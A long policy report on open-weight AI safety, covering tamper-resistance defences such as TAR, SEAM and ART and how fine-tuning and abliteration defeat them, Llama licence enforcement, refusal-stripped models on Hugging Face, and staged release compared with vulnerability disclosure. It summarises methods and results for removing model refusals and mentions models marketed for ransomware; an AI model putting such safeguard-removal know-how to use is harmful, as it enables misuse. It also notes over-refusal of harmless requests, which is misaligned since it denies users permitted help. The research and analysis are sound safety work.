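They scored harm from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. They measured usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, and counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score. If s(X) is the harm score of an altered model X and u(X) its usefulness score, the result for an original model M is

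max s(X) over the altered models X with u(X) ≥ 0.9 × u(M).

Without the second condition, the search can pick models that comply with every request but have lost much of their knowledge. These models would score as dangerous but be of little use to anyone. When the researchers maximised harm alone, for example, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Every one of the 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. Among the five defended versions of Llama 3, TAR lowered the worst case most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR had reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. CRL, a refinement of the Circuit-Breaking method used in Deep Ignorance, kept the model's ordinary ability and reduced the harm caused by benign customisation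 from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR lowered the average harm from deliberate attacks on one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. With four of the seven defences, average harm on two of the models was within 0.04 of the undefended average. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the 8-billion-weight models from the same families.

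TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, but TAR's main purpose was to suppress knowledge, and its refusal version was weak from the start. The benchmark's results are therefore better evidence about defences of refusals than about TAR's 500-step result on biology questions.

### Alterations the designers did not include

In TAR's formula, the developer minimises an average over T, the attacks simulated during training. A real attacker can make any alteration they have the resources to make, whether or not it resembles something in T. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, one kind of attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 58.7% when it was left out of T, but accuracy stayed at 29.7% when it was included. A developer who learns of an attack before release can train against it, but this does not help with attacks discovered afterwards.

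For the same reason, a defence that hides a behaviour is hard to test. The developer can show that the behaviour stays hidden under each alteration tried, but the weights may still contain enough for an untried alteration to bring it back.

Other defences depend on similar assumptions. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen of them and found that each is designed around a limited picture of the attacker, such as a small change to the weights, a short simulated attack or a learned link between harmful and ordinary training. The developer fixes that picture before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train.

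Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, not including TAR or SEAM, on four models. In all 72 runs, continued fine-tuning left the model more harmful than at release, by 0.022 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence, VAA, kept harm below 0.07 throughout on one model, but that model was less capable from the start, and a longer attack might still have succeeded. In some other runs, the model lost general ability as it became more harmful, so the attacker did not always get a useful tool.

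In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR resisted better than SEAM in their tests. Both defences were designed for attackers who would train the model further, which is unnecessary when the model already contains the requested information. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because someone running a model privately can use methods that require fewer resources.

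Kuo and colleagues responded with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is an edit that suppresses a model's refusals without further training. ART works like TAR but simulates this edit instead of fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is worse at giving harmful answers. On one of Google's small Gemma models, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%.

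On a larger Llama model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Developers can therefore add defences as they learn of new attacks, but even with both defences, an altered model was still far easier to misuse than an unaltered one, and the combination covers only the two kinds of alteration its designers simulated.

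### Costs to ordinary users

A defended model performs worse for everyone who downloads it, including the great majority who never intended to attack it. TAR's developers reported an average loss of 10.6 percentage points on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found much larger losses. The corrected TAR model scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4%, and 21.1% on a programming test, down from 54.7%. It often produced nonsense, even in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests on unrelated subjects than the original model did, perhaps because the new training had weakened its existing refusals.

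SEAM reduces the model's general abilities less than TAR does. Its developers measured a loss of under one point on a general knowledge test. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own version on a newer Llama model with different data, the model lost 5 points on the same test, compared with about 21 for TAR. Both defences also made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

A defence that blocks all fine-tuning would remove one of the main reasons to publish weights, so the TAR and SEAM teams both checked that legitimate customisation still worked. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics texts raised its score on economics questions by 5 points and its hazardous biology score by only 2. SEAM models learned four ordinary tasks about as well as undefended models did.

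Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a legitimate user's data contains some of the suppressed material, the fine-tuned model may perform badly. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might find the model unusable and not know why. Economics was an easy test because it has little in common with biological weapons.

### The argument from raising attackers' costs

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that determined attackers will eventually get around TAR, but they argue that it increases the effort and resources an attack initially requires and can supplement other protections. Locks and safes are useful in the same way. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or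 longer attempts, but a buyer can still use it to decide what to keep in the safe.

For an open-weight model, the added cost of fine-tuning has to be large enough to matter. The computing cost is roughly the price per step times the number of steps. The online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in Deep Ignorance cost about $200, or 2 cents each. This is higher than the $50 estimated by Maiwald and colleagues, but still small. At 2 cents a step, the 500 steps that TAR withstands would cost $10, and even the 5,000 originally claimed would cost $100. These figures are rough because steps differ in size.

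Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model, but nobody knows how the number of steps needed to break a defence changes with model size. The essay reports finding no rigorous study of the question. If larger models also take more steps, the protection could become substantial for the largest ones, but if they take fewer, the higher cost per step may not help much.

The cost also has to apply to every practical route. If an attacker can choose among n ways of altering or misusing a model, with costs c₁ to cₙ, the real obstacle is

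cost to the attacker = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Suppose a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning from $10 to $10,000, but an attacker can get around the refusals another way for $20. The defence has raised the attacker's cost by only $10. Kuo and colleagues found TAR and SEAM in roughly this position when they tested them. The higher cost of fine-tuning also offers little protection once an altered copy or a comparable undefended model is public.

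A developer who wants to rely on safeguards being harder to remove should therefore state the attack budget and the kinds of alteration covered, repeat each attack with different random seeds, and report the worst result. The test should also show how protection changes as the attack continues. Zloczower and colleagues recommend tracking harm and general ability throughout, and comparing the results with those of an undefended model under the same attack. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, takes measurements throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single score.

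The argument for this training is strongest where fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. A company that customises a model for its own customers usually wants to keep the safeguards, so it has no reason to search for settings that break them. In one of TamperBench's trials, Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a company's dataset. Booster, a defence tuned for that situation, reduced the resulting harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was largely ineffective against the full-strength attack.

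## Llama's licence and its modified copies on Hugging Face

A licence does not change R(M, b), the set of models that a person could make from the release with budget b. It constrains people only if they obey its terms or the developer enforces them. Meta's Llama models are a good test of how well a licence constrains people, because Meta has attached conditions to the models since 2023 and people have been modifying and reposting them the whole time.

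### From a leaked research model to the community licences

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under terms that forbade commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file sharing. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub over a program that fetched the leaked files, but it could not recover the copies.

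With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta began letting businesses as well as researchers download the weights if they accepted the *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023). Later versions kept this arrangement but changed the details. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred people from training other AI models on Llama's answers. Since Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The terms for modified models in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) reappear almost word for word in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025).

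In August 2026 Meta dropped these conditions for a new family of models. Muse Glimmer is designed to run on a laptop, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). It has 30 billion weights and is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the material. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" in an interview summarised in Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026). Saini describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Meta also promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

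### What Meta asks of people who modify Llama

The Llama licence lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free, and as between them and Meta, they own their changes. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when that version of Llama was released need separate permission. The licence's conditions for derivative models differ from those of Apache 2.0.

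| | Llama 4 licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Everything in Meta's acceptable-use policy | None |
| Name of a published derivative | Must begin with "Llama" | No required name |
| Credit | "Built with Llama" displayed prominently, and a notice file | Existing notices kept, changed files marked |
| What the next recipient must receive | A copy of Meta's agreement | A copy of the Apache licence |
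| Termination | Meta may end the licence after any breach, and the user must then delete the model | A user who brings a patent claim over the material loses the patent licence |

The acceptable-use policy is the part of the licence meant to prevent harm. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or "allow others to use" it, for purposes such as violence, terrorism or the exploitation of children. The policies for Llama 3.2 and later versions also forbid deliberately removing safety measures, so anyone who strips out the model's refusals breaks the terms even if they never use the modified model.

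Some restrictions go beyond crime. In an example from Meta's FAQ, the policy prohibits an electricity company from using Llama to help manage a city's grid, even if a government has certified the company. People and companies based in the European Union may not build on the versions of Llama that handle images as well as text, but they may use products others have built with them. Researchers and public bodies can ask for an exception, and Meta considers each request separately.

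Meta's licence agreement is meant to cover modified copies of Llama as well as the original. If a university publishes a fine-tuned version of Llama 4, and a start-up fine-tunes that version and publishes the result, both have to include the agreement. It incorporates the acceptable-use policy and applies to anyone who uses or distributes any part of the material, so on paper the last user has the same obligations to Meta as the first. Some developers of modified models do pass the terms on. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, reproduces Meta's list of prohibited uses with the new model's name in place of Llama's.

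### Whether the terms bind in practice

To enforce the licence, Meta has to learn that someone has broken it. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers. Meta then has to identify the person, who may have downloaded the file anonymously in another country, and sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the licence.

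Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automated process. If it does, Meta can object to anyone who copies the weights without permission. If it doesn't, the licence works mainly as a contract, and Meta would have to show that the defendant agreed to it. That is easy if the defendant is a company that clicked "I Accept", but much harder if it is someone who got a renamed copy from a site that never displayed the terms.

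The best-known breach is a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. The breach came to light because the researchers had described their work in a paper that June. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. That may well be right, since the researchers had fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and a Meta research executive doubted that so little data could achieve much. But the researchers already had the weights, and Reuters noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms.

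Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. TechRadar named Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the partners and called the decision a significant change from the ban on military uses. So the licence did affect who could openly use Llama for defence work.

Little is known about how developers enforce such policies in less prominent cases. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers in 2023, including developers of closed models. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement. Practice may have improved since. A user whose Llama licence is terminated must delete the model file, but Meta can't check whether they have.

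### How terms disappear as models are reposted

A licence also loses its effect if people receive a model without ever seeing the licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were made from which others. They found that as models passed from one modifier to the next, their licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in violation of the original licence.

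Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into the software built with them, across 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the developers removed restrictive clauses by putting the result under a permissive licence. This figure does not measure how often people lose the terms when they repost a model.

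Licence terms can be lost each time a model is modified, and these losses accumulate. If a fraction q of modifiers keep the original terms and none restores terms that were dropped earlier, the share of copies that still carry them after n modifications is qⁿ. With an invented q of 0.75, 42% of copies would carry the terms after three modifications and 24% after five. The calculation assumes that each modifier chooses independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it shows how most copies can lose the terms after several modifications even when most modifiers keep them.

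A wrong licence label on a modified copy of Llama does not cancel Meta's rights, because only Meta can grant the permissions it holds. It also doesn't show that the uploader intended harm, since many uploaders probably pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the one they received. Wrong labels mainly affect careful users, because people planning a crime would not check the licence anyway. For example, a company lawyer might see "Apache 2.0" and approve a use that Meta prohibits.

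### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Llama 3.3. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that this took less than 10 minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original refused to answer. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which responded to requests involving chemical attacks, stolen card data and child abuse.

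Llama 3.3 came with the standard conditions, and Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires anyone who publishes a modified version to begin its name with "Llama". These terms did not slow the alteration. The experiment showed how quickly someone without much expertise could turn off the model's refusals, but it did not measure whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker more than a textbook would. Llama 3.3 was also well behind the leading open-weight models by then.

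In response, Google called the removal of refusals a known problem for all open models and pointed to the safety tests it runs before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to it told the newspaper that Meta assesses what its open models can do before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Neither account mentions tests on copies with refusals removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

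### What the counts and downloads measure

Different people produced the four figures on how common such models have become, and they counted different things. The 2024 figure comes from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The July count comes from Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

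| Figure | Who supplied it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,500 models | Weidmann, to the Financial Times | Models made with his tool since its release in 2025 |
| 13 million downloads | Weidmann, to the Financial Times | Downloads of models made with his tool |
| More than 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024 | NPR, from Hugging Face's listings | Models altered by abliteration, an edit that suppresses refusals |
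| More than 6,500 models in July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three labels that indicate removed safeguards |

The tenfold rise since 2024 shows that altering models has become easy, but it doesn't measure how many people use the altered models. An automated tool lets one enthusiast publish dozens of models, and the same altered model may appear several times in different compressed sizes. The listings also exclude models whose uploaders chose other labels. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) put the total number of models on Hugging Face at more than 2 million, so the 6,500 listed here would be about 0.3% of them.

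Weidmann's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model. Downloads are a weak sign of use, since one person may download a file repeatedly, software may download it automatically, and a single copy can serve many people. Counts can also be faked. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious copy of an OpenAI model that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Observers suspected the count was inflated to make the file look trustworthy. The copy contained a program for stealing passwords and other data. Researchers linked six more uploads to the same kind of attack, including one advertised as an "uncensored" model, so people looking for altered models may become victims.

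To get from downloads to harm, an analyst would need several more numbers:

extra successful attacks = N × s × (p₁ − p₀).

Here N is the number of users, s the share who attempt something harmful, p₁ their chance of success with the altered model and p₀ their chance with the best alternative. As an invented example, if a million people use altered models and one in 10,000 attempts a serious crime, there are 100 attempts. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 3% adds one successful crime, and raising it from 2% to 12% adds ten. If other tools are just as good, the model adds none. Download counts give a rough idea of N but no information about s, p₁ or p₀.

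Direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal because altered models run on private machines. WXXI News reports that several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography, that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to someone planning scam calls. These accounts show that some people with bad intentions are interested in such models, but not that a model made anyone more capable.

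Image models are an exception, because many people use them through Spaces, applications that run on Hugging Face's servers. The European nonprofit AI Forensics offered an image-editing application there for a week and recorded the requests without producing any pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that 73% of the 1,081 submissions were sexual, even though the application had no adult-content label. Most users who sent sexual requests wanted to undress the person in a photograph. Unlike download counts, these records show what people tried to do, but they cover one application on one site and don't show how people use text models at home.

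### Hugging Face as a point of control

A modified model usually needs a host before large numbers of people can find it. Hugging Face's own rules apply to every upload, whatever the model's licence, and the company can enforce them without going to court. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, published by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records that the site can remove or disable content and suspend accounts. Before uploading, users must take steps to minimise the risk that people will use the material to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content.

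Hugging Face's rule on hacking depends on purpose. The wording archived in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that doesn't refuse requests will usually help with hacking if asked, but its creator may have designed it for fiction, for research, or to stop it from declining harmless requests. Hugging Face says its moderation weighs the tensions in each context, which leaves room for judgement in such cases and makes the outcome hard to predict.

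In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader were still available a month later. They included an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second altered GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting some conditions. Other uploaders also still offered models marketed for attacks. One described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

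That makes it hard to tell what rule the company applies. If the name led to the removal, an uploader could comply by renaming the model without changing its weights. A rule based on capability would treat identical weights alike, but it might also cover the original GLM-5.3, which attempted difficult hacking tasks as released. A rule against removing refusals would be clearer than either, but it would require taking down thousands of models that people may use for harmless purposes.

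A developer can also send a takedown notice to Hugging Face, which accepts them from people who believe an upload infringes their intellectual property. This is probably the quickest way for Meta to enforce Llama's terms against an anonymous uploader. But the uploader can object, and if the objection meets the legal requirements, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action. Meta would then have to defend its claim to own rights in the weights. For a model under Apache 2.0, such as Muse Glimmer, the developer has no use restriction to enforce.

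The effect of taking down a modified copy depends on the model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argues that criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made copies to everyone goes a step further. For Llama 3.3, a ready-made copy saves a person about 10 minutes. It saves far more for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most people could not modify on their own computers, although few of them could run the finished copy either.

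Companies have begun to remove that last difficulty by running altered models for customers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that lets people use a modified GLM-5.3 in a web browser. The operator of such a service receives the requests and could check who is sending them. Abliteration.ai offered optional filters and was working on ways to prevent violence, but had not introduced robust identity checks.

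### Copies the original publisher does not control

A person who wants to keep a model available can post an independent copy, or mirror. Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0 and published a separate acceptable-use policy for it. A mirror on Hugging Face, also titled *Inkling*, offers the same weights under Apache 2.0 alone. Its operator notes that the policy is not part of the Apache licence, and does not make the policy a condition of downloading, using or changing the copy.

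The operator appears to be within the licence. Apache 2.0 allows redistribution without further restrictions, and the operator includes the licence text, identifies the exact version copied and denies any connection with Thinking Machines. The operator also notes that anyone who made a separate agreement with the company may still be bound by it. Thinking Machines' use policy does not carry over to copies of the model, even if everyone involved follows the licence exactly. Meta's use policy, by contrast, is part of the Llama licence, so a mirror of Llama that left it out would break the terms.

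The mirror has probably had little effect, since its page showed only 25 downloads in a month. It would matter more if Thinking Machines deleted the original, because the copy would stay online. Surviving copies can be valuable for research. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and recommends Llama 3.3 instead, which does not help a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment on the older model.

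Hugging Face could still delete this mirror, since it is on the same site, but it can't delete copies hosted elsewhere. A ban by one host can also move models to another. The image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies, and users then reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a private file-sharing archive whose members keep copies of open models, most of them altered, in case hosts remove the originals.

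### The case for altered models

Many people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, head of Alice, a company that helped expose the problem, told NPR that such models are useful for catching criminals and for security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks. SC Media reports that some security firms value altered models for imitating attackers, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary ones for the task.

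Safety research also depends on altered models, because an outside researcher who wants to check tests like OpenAI's needs a copy that doesn't refuse requests. This justifies making altered copies, but it is a weaker reason for releasing them publicly, because a qualified laboratory can make its own or share one privately.

Weidmann's defence is broader. He compares a language model to a search engine and regards criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. He also objects to a few companies deciding which questions everyone may ask, and fears that the powerful will keep unrestricted models for themselves. The complaint has some basis, since ordinary users do have harmless requests refused. It is least convincing when an uploader advertises a model for ransomware, which goes well beyond the adult conversation and controversial opinions that companies may be too cautious about. Andrew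 Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Hosts could try to separate these uses by limiting who can publish or download altered models. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* discusses reserving publication for verified members, mainly to protect the platforms themselves from attacks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, calls the site necessarily permissive and worries that open source could close just as it has gained public support. Verification would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to participate. It would also discourage people who rely on anonymity to upload models marketed for crime, though they could still use another host.

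## Staged release compared with software vulnerability disclosure

Before licences and hosts matter, a developer decides when to publish a model and who may use it first. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, by model size, type of access or group of users. Thinking Machines compares its staged plan to how software companies handle security flaws. The people who can fix a flaw learn of it before the public does. This practice depends on the fix reaching copies already in use, which is difficult even for ordinary software.

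### From a private report to an installed fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software flaw privately and delaying publication so that someone can fix it first. It usually has five steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor that sells the program, or to the maintainers who look after it if it is open source.
2. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, the embargo.
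3. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They may send it in advance to distributors that package the program for others.
4. They publish the fix, and the researcher publishes the technical details at the same time or somewhat later.
5. The people who run the program install the fix.

Vulnerability disclosure depends largely on goodwill. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to answer a report quickly, even if they have nothing substantive to say yet. It also notes that GitHub's private reporting tool has no field for a disclosure date, so the reporter and the maintainers have to agree on one themselves. No law enforces the rules on who may know what and when, and according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, they work because the participants want them to.

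A vendor with no deadline may leave a flaw unfixed for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore publishes what it finds after a fixed period. Its *90+30 policy* sets out the rule the team followed from 2021 until November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero published anyway, unless the vendor needed only another two weeks. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

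Project Zero has dropped the extra month and will shorten the deadline twice more, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, announced shorter deadlines the same month.

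| Policy | Time allowed for a fix | Details published after a timely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days | 30 days after the fix |

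Both changes respond to AI. If there is a chance p each day that someone else finds the same flaw, the chance that it stays secret for D days is

(1 − p)ᴰ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a secret flaw has a 1% chance of being discovered each day. It then has a 74% chance of staying secret for 30 days and a 40% chance of staying secret for 90. Project Zero thinks language models have raised the daily chance, because they help attackers search for flaws. They also help attackers work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, so withholding details for another month after the fix protects hardly anyone.

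The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that they would have to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by contrast, leaves the timetable open by default, on the grounds that complex flaws may need longer collaboration.

None of these deadlines covers the fifth step. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, distinguishes the delay between a fix and its installation from an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap". During this gap, a supplier has a fix, but the companies that build products on its code have not yet passed it on.

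### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Each step of the disclosure process for these flaws was under strain.

A PHP developer had noticed signs of one of the problems in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had yet shown how to attack it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the work stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported another route less than two weeks later, so a single finder evidently could not have kept the problem secret. The project has few people to handle such reports. Tom's Hardware's *PHP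 vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) lists one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 22 October. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline, in which the embargo broke down over about 17 hours:

- Around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, without technical details. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.
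- Around 20:00, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- At 03:59 on 21 October, Fastly saw the first request from a scanning tool named after the flaws.
- At 07:41, the software supplier Chainguard published versions of PHP containing the fix, more than six hours early, so attackers could study the repair before most users could install it.

Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the people who spread the catalogue numbers was a self-employed consultant whose contact had said there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted several researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not only to customers. Someone may also have known about the vulnerability much earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected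 Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. It is unclear how the attacker got the information.

The embargo still gave the maintainers about ten weeks to write and test a fix, so when the news leaked they only had to release it sooner. If the same leak had happened in August, every PHP site would have been exposed with no fix to install.

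Installing the fix took much longer than releasing it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked sites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October.

| Sites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| On five networks whose hosting companies update PHP for customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| On four cloud networks where each owner installs updates | 12.5% | 22.7% |

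These are minimum figures, because some suppliers install a fix without changing the version number that outsiders can see. The difference is too wide for this to explain most of it. The rate was lower among sites on old versions of PHP, where 2.8% of about 265,000 had moved to a fixed version after two weeks. IPinfo's count would miss sites that used the source code repairs the PHP team had offered for some of those versions. On 19 November more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

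ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The number of break-ins was low partly because the attack proved hard to carry out against real servers and many organisations had taken their sites offline while they updated. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a broken embargo protects people when the attack is easy.

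### GPT-2, the first staged release of a language model

In 2019, OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2, a model that continued a passage of text more fluently than earlier models. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published four sizes of the model over nearly nine months.

| Date | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million |
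| May 2019 | 355 million |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

Phones can now run far more capable models, so the case matters for its method rather than for the danger of the model.

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University studied how credible readers found the model's text. A University of Oregon group looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether people could detect the output of fine-tuned versions. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models could produce propaganda for each. This was a small test of what others could do by modifying the model, six years before OpenAI ran the same kind of test on gpt-oss.

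In June 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own copy. He decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the group behind much of Deep Ignorance. On 22 August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication with 1.5 billion weights, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could then download a similar model, but OpenAI withheld the original for about ten more weeks.

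OpenAI reported when it published the full model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a study by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release. This was an early marginal-risk argument, with OpenAI's own earlier release as the baseline.

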